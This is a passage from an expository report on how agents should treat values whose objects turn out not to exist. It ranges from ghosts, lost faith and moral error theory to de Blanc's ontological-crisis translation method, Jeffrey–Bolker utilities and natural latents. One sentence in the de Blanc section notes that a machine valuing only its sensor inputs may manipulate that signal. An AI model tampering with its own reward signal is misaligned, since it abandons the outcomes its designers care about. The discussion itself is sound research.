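The comparison of the three agents also applies here, but it doesn't favour rescue. A villager could consistently drop the wish, transfer it to something else, or keep it unchanged in case a ghost ever appears. A confused villager doesn't risk having a utility function that is zero everywhere, and so has much less reason to prefer a transfer.

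Stretching the rule to cover absent objects can also do harm. Parfit remarks that we are right to say there were no witches, only persecuted women. A witch-hunter who hated witches for their own sake might learn this and decide that witches had "turned out to be" these women, and that he should feel about them as he had felt about witches. He would then go on hating innocent people. The women were there when he used the word, but nothing about them made them witches.

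People sometimes disagree about whether the object is absent or only different from what they thought. Kammerer's *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* describes illusionists as claiming that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, seems to exist but does not. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, notes that some people find the ethical implications objectionable because they take illusionists to deny consciousness itself. Frankish says illusionism denies only the special properties that philosophers have traditionally thought make experience conscious. If we care about pain as a state that people are in, and were wrong about its properties, the rule for warmth applies and we should go on relieving pain. If we cared about the special property, we are closer to the villager's position, and the rule doesn't settle what we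 should do.

The villager may still feel the affection they once had for the ghosts. They would need another argument for directing it towards something else, perhaps one based on what they felt before anyone had mentioned ghosts.

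## Responses to a value built on a false belief

Suppose the second villager, as a small child, missed a grandmother who had died. An aunt comforted the child by saying that the grandmother now lived in the graveyard and was happy when people brought her food. The child's concern for ghosts grew out of an attachment to a real person. After learning that there are no ghosts, the villager can go back to missing the grandmother and ask what that feeling supports without the aunt's story.

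One response is rewinding, which means going back to the attitude someone held before a false belief shaped it and starting again from there with true beliefs. Yudkowsky describes it in an Arbital article, where his main example is a believer who loses a whole theory of right and wrong.

### Losing God and losing caloric

According to divine command theory, an act's goodness consists in God's wanting it. This is a belief about what goodness is, whereas the woman who put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else just wanted very badly to please God. If someone who holds the theory concludes that there is no God, her theory implies that nothing is good.

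Yudkowsky sees three ways she could respond:

- She can despair at the gap that God has left in the universe, which nothing else can fill.
- She can keep the theory and attach it to the nearest thing to a God.
- She can drop the theory, go back to the feelings she had before she adopted it, and work out what they support in a world without God.

As with warmth, Yudkowsky can't use consistency to choose between these three responses, so he again appeals to what seems sensible to a person who is still confused. He expects that person to find despair the least attractive and rewinding the most attractive.

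Suppose that people who valued warmth believed, as Carnot did, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and built a moral theory in which caloric is what makes warm things good. Then physicists discover that caloric does not exist. If these people kept their theory and looked for the nearest thing to caloric, they might settle on electricity. They would then have reason to prefer a cold house full of charged batteries to a warm one. But they still have the good feelings about warmth that they had before they believed in caloric. If they start again from those feelings, they will value the motion of the particles that warms their bath.

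Yudkowsky describes the caloric theory as a line of reasoning that led people astray. The default rule about heat protected a feeling that people had before they had any theory, and it was never meant to protect conclusions like this one. People can revise a theory as easily as any other belief, so they can take it back if they built it on a mistake.

He also compares how far each response has to stretch the believer's old ideas. She would have to stretch divine command theory a long way to keep it, because the nearest thing to a God might be the head of her church, who didn't create the world and doesn't know everything. Her sympathy for a hungry neighbour hardly needs stretching, since the neighbour still exists and is still hungry.

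Rewinding need not change a person's conclusion. A villager might refuse to pollute the well because it would anger a water spirit. After ceasing to believe in the spirit, the villager could return to an ordinary concern for the neighbours who drink from the well and reach the same rule.

How to rewind is less clear when the false belief was there from the start. If the believer's parents taught her about God before she could talk, there is no earlier time to go back to. If she feels guilty about working on the Sabbath, she can't tell from the guilt whether she would have felt it without the religion. She has to guess what she would have been like with a different childhood, and more than one guess may be reasonable.

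### Aliens who obey a Hive Queen

Some attitudes have no object, even in principle. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who grow up accepting commands from a Hive Queen. They feel, without putting it into words, that the Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. Then one alien begins to suspect that she doesn't know everything.

These aliens were born with their version of divine command theory, so they have no earlier view to return to. They can only give up on rightness or rescue it as best they can. They might decide that a command is valid if the Queen who gives it knows a great deal, or they might try to build a superintelligent Queen who knows as much as possible, if that would feel better to them. Yudkowsky adds that they would probably just ask the Queen what to do. This is less silly than it sounds, since people also have to rely on their existing sense of "should" when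 they decide what to do about that sense.

Yudkowsky would have the aliens look for the nearest thing to an all-knowing Queen, but would not have the believer look for the nearest thing to a God. The aliens and the believer differ in how they came by their attitudes, not in what the attitudes are. This difference may not be sharp, since someone who has been devout for sixty years may find it as hard to feel differently as an alien would.

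People may also resemble the aliens more in their moral beliefs than in their belief in God. In *Moral Fictionalism* (2011), Joyce describes childhood as one long advertising campaign for ideas such as right, wrong and what people deserve. He thinks it likely that evolution made us receptive to these ideas because thinking this way helped our ancestors have more children. If so, a believer can return to the values they held before they believed in God, but perhaps not to a state in which no act seemed simply wrong.

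### Alice and private property

Alice, another of Yudkowsky's characters, holds a moral theory that does not depend on a false belief. She began with ordinary feelings about owning things and deserving a reward for effort. Her parents, mild libertarians, told her truthfully that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. Over time she came to believe that property can change hands only by consent, and that breaking this rule deprives people of their just rewards. She never believed that objects carry tiny labels naming their owners, or that God distributed the world's property at the beginning of time.

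Then Alice realises that property consists of atoms, and that even her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with air that belongs to everyone. She wonders whether anyone can own an atom. She could conclude that nobody owns or deserves anything. She could return to her early feelings about ownership and think the matter through again. Or she could keep her theory and say that she owns a changing collection of carbon atoms, whichever ones they are at any moment.

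Yudkowsky thinks it is far from obvious that Alice should rewind. The believer's theory depended centrally on God, but Alice's theory can keep all its internal connections in a world of atoms. Her theory has also influenced the intuitions she would use to judge the matter, so keeping it will probably seem natural to her.

These points don't show that the theory is good. The history of the two Germanys is true, but a strict rule about consent doesn't follow from it, and parents with different politics would have chosen different true facts. If the reason for rewinding is that the believer reasoned badly, it isn't clear why rewinding should apply only when a belief is false.

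### Which moral theories to keep

Yudkowsky raises this problem in connection with extrapolated volition. A superintelligent machine that tried to work out what Alice would want if she knew all the facts would need a rule for handling her moral theories, and he thinks any of these might be reasonable:

- Keep a theory unless that would mean stretching it enormously.
- Be sceptical of any theory that the person reached by fragile reasoning, even if it would be easy to keep.
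- Keep only the feelings and intuitions that came before any theory.

One argument for keeping theories is that a person should still recognise their own views after the correction. Suppose Alice had also believed that rightness is a basic ingredient of the universe. That belief would need correcting, but discarding all her views about property just because she expressed them with the word "should" would be excessive. If she had made no factual mistake about property, she would hardly regard losing those views as help.

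People are very bad at constructing moral theories. Yudkowsky suspects that most of the theories people hold today are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often choose moral principles for how strongly they seem to support a favoured group. A machine that tried to preserve all these theories might be unable to reconcile them.

The history of slavery makes the choice harder. People came gradually to believe that all thinking beings should have rights, some of them through beliefs that Yudkowsky counts as factual mistakes, such as that God created all human souls equal and loves them equally. Christian theology seems to have contributed to the opposition to slavery. If we went back to the values people held before each false belief influenced them, we might lose a very good principle.

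This is a serious problem for the advice Yudkowsky gives the believer, because equality before God depended on God just as divine command theory did. One reply is that a person who rewinds can come to value equality again, since sympathy for someone in chains doesn't require any view about souls. But people had that sympathy throughout the centuries when they kept slaves, so we can't be confident that it would have been enough to make them reject slavery.

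It also matters whose past we examine. An atheist today may believe in equal rights because of what she has seen of other people, without ever having believed in souls. Her own reasoning contains no false belief about God, although the history of the idea does. If only her reasoning counts, she keeps the principle, while a nineteenth-century Christian who held the same principle would have to rewind. If the history also counts, hardly any moral theory is safe. Yudkowsky's argument about slavery seems to be a good reason to look at what supports a belief now as well as how it arose.

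Keeping every explicit theory would not have been safe either. In a review of Joyce's 2024 book *Morality*, the philosopher Morris (2025) points out that moral arguments helped to end slavery, but that moral arguments for the status quo were also among the strongest obstacles to ending it.

Yudkowsky also considers leaving the decision until someone can see the results. Starting again from people's raw feelings might produce selfish and rather angry values, while preserving their theories might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to Hell. Nobody can yet work out which would happen, so we could let one person look at both results and reject whichever is horrifying. But that person might reject a result only because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky admits that ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future that cared so little for a glorious death in battle.

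### If moral words refer to nothing

Some philosophers think that all moral values rest on a false belief. According to moral error theory, people who call an act wrong are trying to describe a real property of the act, but nothing has that property. On the usual version, an act is wrong only if everyone has a reason to avoid it, whatever they want, and there are no such reasons. Error theorists usually accept that people have reasons that depend on their aims. One of them, Joyce, compares their attitude to morality with an atheist's attitude to religion.

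In his 2024 book, Joyce gives three arguments for error theory, but Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds none persuasive. One, for example, assumes that the world contains only physical facts. Even if error theory is true, we would still have to decide what to do with moral thought. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, separate the descriptive question of whether moral thought fits reality from the normative question of which concepts we should use. Someone who has answered the descriptive question might still abandon, retain, reform or replace moral thought.

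Jaquet (2020), in *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, compares religion with arithmetic to show that whether to give up a set of false beliefs depends partly on how useful they are. An atheist usually stops believing that God disapproves of things. But if we discovered that there are no numbers, and that all of arithmetic is therefore false, we would surely go on adding up bills.

Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, introduces the choices with a story. Errol has just finished a dissertation defending error theory when he finds his friend Rachel watching a news report about a serial killer. "Isn't that awful?" she asks him. The main positions would have Errol respond in different ways:

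| Position | What Errol believes | How he answers Rachel |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism | Nothing is morally awful | Says that he hates serial killers, or says nothing |
| Conservationism | The killings are awful, though in the seminar room he believes that nothing is | Says "yes" and means it |
| Fictionalism | Nothing is morally awful, but he immerses himself in the moral story | Says "yes" as part of the story |
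| Substitutionism | He disapproves of the killings | Says "yes", meaning that he disapproves |

Lutz asks which policy would best serve aims that nearly everyone has, such as believing what is true and keeping one's friends. He can't ask what Errol morally ought to do, because on Errol's view that question has no answer.

**Abolitionism.** Abolitionists would give up moral judgments just as chemists gave up phlogiston. Their best argument is that moral thinking is harmful as well as false. Each side in a war usually believes it is in the right, and people who see a dispute as a matter of principle are less willing to compromise. Morris cites Stankov and Lee (2016), who compared how much people in different countries emphasise morality with how much they approve of violence. Approval of violence was below average in eight of the ten countries that emphasised morality least and above average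 in seven of the ten that emphasised it most. This is suggestive, but countries differ in many other ways, and living with violence may lead people to moralise more. Morris claims only that defenders of morality can't take its benefits for granted.

Lutz doubts that people could stop thinking morally even if they tried, and thinks that if they did, they would lose a useful check on their behaviour. Errol hates murder, but if he relied on calculation alone, he might wrongly conclude that a murder would be in his interest. Joyce isn't an abolitionist, but he finds such fears exaggerated. Someone who stops believing that it is wrong to punch babies doesn't suddenly want to punch them, and may still step in when somebody else punches one.

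**Conservationism.** The philosopher Jonas Olson thinks that in everyday life Errol should keep believing that murder is wrong, and attend to error theory only in detached settings such as a seminar. This keeps all the benefits of sincere moral belief, which no pretence could fully match. One objection is that Errol would believe something he also believes is false. Olson replies that this happens all the time. For example, you may know that a politician is a liar and still believe her during a brilliant speech. Lutz answers that you don't hold both beliefs at once in this case, because you change your mind during the speech and change it back afterwards. If Errol did this deliberately, he would avoid the contradiction, but his moral convictions would come and go as it suited him.

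**Fictionalism.** Joyce wants to keep some of the benefits of moral belief without the false beliefs. He imagines Mary, who believed in astrology as a teenager and no longer does. She can still joke that a colleague is cheerful because he is a Sagittarius. Joyce's fictionalist goes further than Mary and becomes absorbed in morality the way people become absorbed in a film. He feels guilt and anger and thinks about his choices in moral terms, but if someone pressed him in a serious discussion, he would admit that none of it is true. The main benefit is self-control. A person tempted to steal can easily talk himself into it if he is weighing pros and cons, but less easily if he thinks of stealing as something one just doesn't do.

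Lutz thinks this leads to a dilemma. A spectator who runs onto the stage to save the princess has mistaken a story for reality. If the moral story stops Errol from stealing, he seems to be making the same mistake, and if it doesn't stop him, it has no benefit. The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a play can move people and make them kinder afterward without their mistaking it for reality. Lutz also allows that a little self-deception might do more good than harm.

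Morris raises a difficulty that may be more serious. The fictionalist has to treat moral rules as final, so that he doesn't reconsider them whenever he is tempted. But he also knows that he adopted them because they were useful and may revise them when they no longer are, and a rule seems no longer useful exactly when he is tempted to break it.

Fictionalists must also choose which moral story to adopt. Gerritsen (2022) points out in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism* that Joyce's only reason for keeping morality is that it helps people get what they want. A fictionalist should therefore adopt the story that helps most, which is very unlikely to be the one they already believed. Gerritsen argues that the best story for a group of fictionalists would resemble a contract that each person accepts for their own benefit, and that it would leave out many familiar obligations. A duty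 to help strangers who can never return the favour might survive among people who already care about strangers, but people who don't care about them would have no reason to include it.

Lutz's own proposal, substitutionism, is to replace each moral belief with a belief about something real. To find the replacement, he distinguishes two kinds of belief about God. A being must be all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good and the creator of the universe to count as God, so belief in these features is non-negotiable. But if a being with all these features existed and had never given Moses the Ten Commandments, we would say that God exists and the story about Moses is wrong, so belief in that story is negotiable.

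The concept of wrongness also has non-negotiable features, and according to error theorists nothing has all of them. Lutz suggests dropping the feature that nothing has and using what is left, which he calls the salvaged concept. Lutz acknowledges that the result isn't morality, but it may be close enough to live by. In the version he prefers, Errol replaces "murder is wrong" with "I disapprove of murder". The new statement is true and gives him a reason not to murder anyone.

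Rachel will misunderstand Errol, since she thinks he is calling the killings wrong in the ordinary sense. Lutz compares this to a scavenger hunt for shapes with four equal sides, in which your partner can't tell a rhombus from a square. If you point to a rhombus and say "there's a square", you have said something false, but your partner finds what you both need. Errol is as repelled by the killer as Rachel is, which is mainly what she wants to know.

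Jaquet objects that substitutionism is a form of abolitionism. Abolitionists want to get rid of moral judgments, but they can accept Errol's belief that he disapproves of murder, because it isn't a moral judgment. If Errol expressed that belief with a new word, "rong", nobody would call the word moral, and adding a *w* can't make it moral. A possible reply is that the spelling matters to listeners. Abolitionists who think that moral talk inflames arguments will not want Errol to say "wrong", whatever he means by it.

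Substitutionism looks like the believer's choice to attach a theory to the nearest real thing. In Lutz's example, that thing is Errol's disapproval of murder, which he may well have felt before he had any theory, so rewinding would take him to the same place. The two choices lead to different results when the disapproval itself came from a false belief. A man who disapproves of Sunday work only because he thought God forbade it could truthfully say, the day after losing his faith, that he still disapproves of it. If he replaced his old belief with the belief that he disapproves of Sunday work, he would keep a rule that he would drop if he rewound.

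All four positions also depend on what people want. *The Goal Problem in the 'Now What' Problem* argues that if philosophers in this debate describe people's goals in enough detail to show that a proposal would serve those goals, most people probably won't have them. For example, someone who values honesty above getting along with others might reasonably prefer abolitionism, while someone with little self-control might do better with a fiction.

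McPherson and Plunkett point to a deeper difficulty for error theorists who reject every kind of "should", including the kind that depends on our aims. It is unclear what these theorists could mean by asking what we should do with moral language.

### What God would want, if God existed

A former believer might try to keep her old way of life by slightly rewording her goal, from "do what God wants" to "do what God would want if God existed." The new goal is coherent, since people also ask themselves what a hero from a novel would do.

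This response sounds like fictionalism, but it doesn't require the former believer to pretend anything. Jaquet distinguishes two attitudes that a viewer can have to a television series about detectives. A viewer telling a friend the plot has ordinary true beliefs about what happens in the story, while a viewer absorbed in an episode makes believe that the detectives are real. Joyce's fictionalist is like the absorbed viewer. The former believer is more like the viewer describing the plot, because even in the most serious discussion she can maintain that God would have wanted her to visit the sick. The response therefore avoids Lutz's objection about running onto the stage.

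But the former believer also loses some of what the absorbed viewer has. She used to think that visiting the sick was good because God wanted it, and she no longer believes there is a God who wants it. She needs some further reason to care what an imaginary being would want. Jaquet similarly argues that the belief that an act is wrong "in the moral fiction" is an ordinary belief about a story, not a moral judgment.

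She also has to decide which God she means. If she means the God her church described, she will get definite answers, but she may have no other reason to accept some of them. For example, if her church taught that God disapproves of homosexuality, she would go on disapproving of it even though God doesn't exist. A fictionalist who chose a story for its usefulness could leave that part out, and someone who rewound would ask whether she had ever objected to homosexuality before her church told her to.

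If she uses "God" to mean any being who might have created the universe, there are far too many candidates, and they would want different things. Adding that God is good doesn't help, because on her old theory "good" just means "what God wants". She could instead define God as a being who knows everything and loves everyone equally. That gives more attractive answers, but then she could leave God out and ask what a fully informed and loving person would want. She would also have to explain why she chose love rather than a desire for burnt offerings. Her best explanation may be that she cared about other people before she had any theory about God.

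## Computing a translation from the old model to the new one

A former believer can look for a replacement for God by asking what she cared about before she had a theory, but the coin-collecting robot has no such earlier concerns. It has an old world model with a utility function and a new world model without one, but no rule *m* for translating arrangements of particles back into coins. In his 2011 paper on ontological crises, de Blanc proposed a way to compute such a rule from the two models alone.

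De Blanc argues that an agent's utility function has to be about hidden states of the world, so it needs translating when the agent's list of states changes. A utility function about only the agent's sensory inputs would avoid this problem, because those inputs stay the same when its model changes. But people who build a machine care about what it does to the world, and the machine may try to manipulate a signal that stands in for the world.

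### Matching two models

The method works for finite state models. At each step the agent is in one of a limited number of hidden states. It acts, moves to a new state and gets a sensor reading, and each of these happens with a certain probability. Two kinds of matrix, or table of numbers, describe the whole model:

- The transition matrix Tˣ gives the effects of action *x*. Each column stands for a current state and lists the probability of each next state.
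- The output matrix A gives the sensor readings. Each column stands for a state and lists the probability of each reading.

Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 marks the new one. The actions and sensor readings are the same in both, because only the agent's beliefs have changed.

The translation φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. It has a row for each old state and a column for each new state, and every column adds up to 1. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U:

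U_new(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ × U_old(i)

If φ treats a new state as an equal mix of two old states, one worth 10 and the other worth 4, the new state is worth 7. The translation runs from new to old because the utility function is defined only on old states.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

- It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states.
- If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should pair each new state with the old state that plays the same part.
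- If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly a pairing of this kind.

He expects the old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality. This is plausible when the agent has miscounted something, but less plausible when it has believed in something that never existed.

To make "nearly" precise, he introduces a second translation from old states to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse of φ. With a good pair of translations, the agent can use either model to predict what happens in the other. It can translate a new state into old terms, work out the effect of an action with the old model, and translate the result back. The combined matrix for this detour is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. The sensor readings should also match. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that make this sum as small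 as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possibilities, and here we also add up the results for all the columns. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if something has zero probability under *q* but not under *p*.

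The paper's formula compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ, but φ⁻¹ and A₀ generally can't be multiplied, because φ⁻¹ has a column for each old state and A₀ has a row for each sensor reading. The paper's explanation in words compares A₁ with A₀φ and A₀ with A₁φ⁻¹, and the dimensions match in both comparisons.

In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why the method uses this measure, since D(*p* ‖ *q*) and D(*q* ‖ *p*) usually differ. The paper gives no reason. The sum includes translations in both directions, so exchanging the two models leaves the total unchanged, and the asymmetry matters less. But a different measure could still lead to a different φ, and so to a different utility function. Another reader thought it was too early to look for an algorithm when so many philosophical questions about ontologies were still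 open. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

### The corridor with five places

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end, so that place has a utility of 1 and the others have 0.

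The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The obvious choice is to stand at the new right end. There may be a weak case for standing one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other choice would be odd.

De Blanc searched for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill climbing, which means starting with random numbers and making small improvements until no more are possible. Different starting points led to different stopping points, so he kept the best of ten runs. It gave this φ:

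| | New place 1 (left end) | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle place is about half old place 2 and half old place 3. Only new place 5 corresponds to the old right end, so the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent walks to the right end as it should. If it had wanted to stand in old place 2, new place 2 would have utility 1 and the new middle place would have utility 0.503.

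The translation is less accurate in the middle. Suppose the agent is in new place 3 and steps left, which certainly takes it to new place 2. To predict this through the old model, the agent first translates new place 3 into old place 2 or old place 3, with roughly equal probability. The step then leads to old place 1 or old place 2. The printed φ⁻¹ translates old place 2 into new place 2 with probability 0.715, so predicting through the old model gives the correct result a probability of only about 0.496 × 0.715 = 0.355.

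De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. His figures show this for the ends of the corridor, but the middle place in the new model comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. The corridor was a fairly easy test because the agent's goal was at an end, where its sensors could recognise it.

### What the method does with ghosts

Everything in the old corridor has some counterpart in the new one. To see what happens when an object is missing, we can apply the method to two very small models of a graveyard, invented for this report.

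In the first illustration, the villager's old model has two states: "ghost pleased, smoke", worth 1, and "ghost displeased, clear air", worth 0. Lighting incense always leads to the state with smoke, and not lighting it always leads to the state with clear air. The villager then stops believing in ghosts and adopts a new model whose states are just "smoke" and "clear air". If we list the smoke state first, both models have the same matrices, with a slash separating the rows:

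- T for lighting incense: (1 1 / 0 0)
- T for not lighting it: (0 0 / 1 1)
- A: (1 0 / 0 1)

If φ and φ⁻¹ pair smoke with smoke and clear air with clear air, every prediction matches and the sum is 0, its minimum. The new utilities are then 1 for smoke and 0 for clear air. A villager who lit incense to please the ghosts now wants smoke for its own sake, and would value smoke from a smouldering rubbish heap just as much.

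Any method that meets the first two requirements, whatever its formula, must give smoke the value that the pleased ghost had, because the names of the states don't count and the structures are identical.

A model with two states may be too simple to contain the concept of a ghost. The villager's ghosts presumably remember their families and enjoy company, and a model that included these traits would differ in structure from a model of smoke, which might well prevent the match. But the method would still attach the value to whatever came closest in structure, perhaps living people, who also have these traits.

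In the second illustration, the villager can bow to the graveyard or walk past. In the old model, bowing always leads to "ghost pleased" and walking past always leads to "ghost displeased", but the graveyard looks the same in both states. The new model has only one state, "graveyard". φ therefore has a single column, with probability *p* for "ghost pleased" and 1 − *p* for "ghost displeased". φ⁻¹ must map both old states to "graveyard".

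The new model can predict the sensor readings perfectly, but it can't reproduce the old difference between bowing and walking past. After either action, its translated prediction is "ghost pleased" with probability *p*. There are two old states to start from, so the sum is:

−2 log *p* − 2 log(1 − *p*)

With natural logarithms, this is about 4.8 when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its minimum of about 2.8 when *p* is 0.5. The best translation therefore sets *p* to 0.5. If a pleased ghost was worth 1 and a displeased one 0, the graveyard is now worth 0.5 whether the villager bows or walks past, so this value gives the villager no reason to bow.

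This outcome looks right, and someone with a cancelled desire would behave the same way. But the 0.5 is the value of a ghost that is equally likely to be pleased or displeased, not the value of having no ghost. Suppose the villager could turn the graveyard into a field worth 0.4. If φ still translated the graveyard with those even odds, the villager would keep the graveyard for the sake of a ghost they no longer believe in.

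The two illustrations go wrong for the same reason. Every column of φ adds up to 1, so φ always translates a new state into an old state or a mixture of old states, even if the new state has no counterpart in the old model.

We could add "no counterpart" to the list of old states, but then we would have to give it a utility, which is the choice the second villager faced in scoring worlds without ghosts. We would also need a rule for when to use it. Using it whenever the models fit badly would fail, because the fit is perfect in the smoke example, where the result is wrong, and the sum is about 6.9 for the printed corridor matrices, where the result is right.

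### Judging the new world with the old model

The villager could also leave the utility function alone and keep the old model for the sole purpose of applying it. The new model would predict what the villager will see after each act, and the old model would interpret what they see. If *s* is a series of acts and observations, its value is:

value(s) = Σᵢ P_old(i | s) × U_old(i)

Here P_old(*i* | *s*) is the probability that the old model assigns to old state *i* after *s*. Wei Dai says this resembles the way people cope with physics.

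In the smoke example, this gives the same result as φ. The villager sees smoke, the old model implies that the ghost is pleased, and smoke is worth 1. In the bowing example, the results differ. The old model implies that the ghost is pleased if the villager bowed and displeased otherwise, so the villager will keep bowing forever.

This procedure preserves the value completely, but also the mistake. A villager who knows the truth seems to have little reason to accept it. They wanted the ghosts to be happy, and bowing now only makes an outdated model imply that they are.

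The old model may also rule out what the agent observes. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts at the left end and takes three steps to the right. According to its four-place model, it must now be at the right end. It is actually in the fourth of five places, and its sensors detect neither end. The old model gives this reading a probability of 0, so the agent can't update its beliefs, because the formula would require dividing by 0.

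If the old model instead allowed a small chance that a step fails, the agent would conclude that one of its steps had failed and that it was in the third of four places. It would take one more step and arrive at the real right end, with a false explanation of how it got there. An old model of a corridor can therefore remain useful for a long time. For ghosts, the same flexibility is a drawback, because a believer can usually explain an unexpected observation by attributing it to the ghosts' bad mood.

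### Giving values to propositions

The robot crashed because its utility function needed a complete description of the world in the old terms. Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent doesn't need such a function. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, in which the agent assigns a number to each possible physical arrangement of the universe. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to be able to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

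Demski prefers a framework based on the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to propositions, such as "there is a coin under the sofa". The agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but it never needs a proposition that describes the world completely. There may be no such proposition, since it may always be possible to add more detail.

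The values have to fit together. A proposition E can be true along with some other proposition F or without it, and the value of E must be the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

V(E) = [P(E and F) × V(E and F) + P(E and not F) × V(E and not F)] / P(E)

Let E be "I light incense" and F be "the ghosts are happy". Suppose lighting incense is worth 10 to a villager if the ghosts are happy and 0 otherwise, and the villager thinks they will be happy with probability 0.7 if there is incense. Then E is worth 7. If this probability drops to 0.01, E is worth 0.1, but E and F together are still worth 10.

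This removes the cause of the robot's crash. When the robot learns particle physics, it gains many new propositions about particles, but "there is a coin under the sofa" stays on the list with its old value, so nobody has to write a new utility function for particles. The robot still has to judge how likely it is that there is a coin, given what it knows about the particles. *m* was supposed to do much of this work, but the robot can now do it one case at a time and with some uncertainty.

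The framework can also represent missing objects, because "there are no ghosts" is a proposition like any other. But the averaging rule doesn't determine its value. The villager can satisfy the rule whether they regard the absence of ghosts as a great loss or as unimportant. If the villager is completely certain that there are no ghosts, the rule can't give a value to "the ghosts are happy", since that would require dividing by a probability of 0.

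A critical review published with the post accepts that the problem of changing ontologies is real, but finds "only … some hint of a solution at best" in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. The reviewer says a full solution would have to specify the language the agent forms propositions in and how observations change the values of those propositions, and then prove something useful about how such an agent behaves. The reviewer also thinks that agents can keep their utility functions, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, another theory that solves the ontology problem with some restrictions of its own.

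### When a translation is certain to exist

De Blanc looks for the best translation between two known models. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent that doesn't yet know what the other model is like can be sure that one of its own latent variables will have a translation in that model.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These might be two pockets of gas some distance apart in a container. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains any connection between the two parts, but Bob's may be nothing like Alice's. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers. This is certain only if her variable meets two conditions:

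- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows the value of the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, and X₂ gives none about X₁.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ is enough by itself to work out the value of the variable, and so is X₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas very nearly meets them. We can measure it in either pocket, and once we know it, we can learn practically nothing about the positions of the molecules in one pocket from the exact positions of those in the other.

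These conditions are provably sufficient. Informally, redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each contain the value of Alice's variable, so they share this information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that value too.

Redundancy is also necessary. Suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. The rules allow this because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. To guarantee a translation whatever Bob does, we must therefore be able to work out Alice's variable from X₁ alone. Bob could equally have used X₂, so we must also be able to work out Alice's variable from X₂ alone.

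Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In their worked example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two answers nearly always match, and knowing one batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her answer.

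An old scientific theory and its replacement can take the places of Alice and Bob. Someone who thought heat was a fluid, caloric, could still measure the temperature of two pockets of gas. A later theory that made the same predictions about the two pockets and explained the connection between them would have to contain temperature in some form. This helps explain why people who valued warmth could go on valuing it when physicists gave up caloric.

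The guarantee may cover only part of what someone cared about. A 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, covers variables that meet a weaker redundancy condition. A reader gives an example in the comments. In cold weather, your mirror may fog up and you may get goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperatures, then once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature, but you still don't know the exact temperature. The post's theorem implies that there is also a coarser variable you can work out from either sign, here roughly whether it is cold enough for fog. Someone who cared about the exact temperature would be sure of a translation only for this coarser variable.

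The original proof contained a mistake that its authors couldn't repair, but a computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. It shows that the coarser variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original variable, and others have since reduced this factor to 96. Even with the smaller factor, the result is useful in practice only if the original variable meets the weaker conditions very closely.

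Everyday concepts are also more complicated than temperature. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a less technical introduction, describes natural latents as a low-level tool and suggests that concepts like cars and trees are structures built from several of them. Happiness is presumably such a structure too.

In the smoke example, the ghost's pleasure is a natural latent. Suppose two people watch the graveyard from opposite ends. In the old model, either of them can tell from the smoke whether the ghost is pleased, and once they know that, one person's view gives no further information about the other's. The theorem therefore guarantees that "the ghost is pleased" has a translation in the new model, which is "there is smoke". The theorem is about information, and the two statements carry the same information in this model, but it doesn't follow that smoke has the feelings the villager cared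 about.

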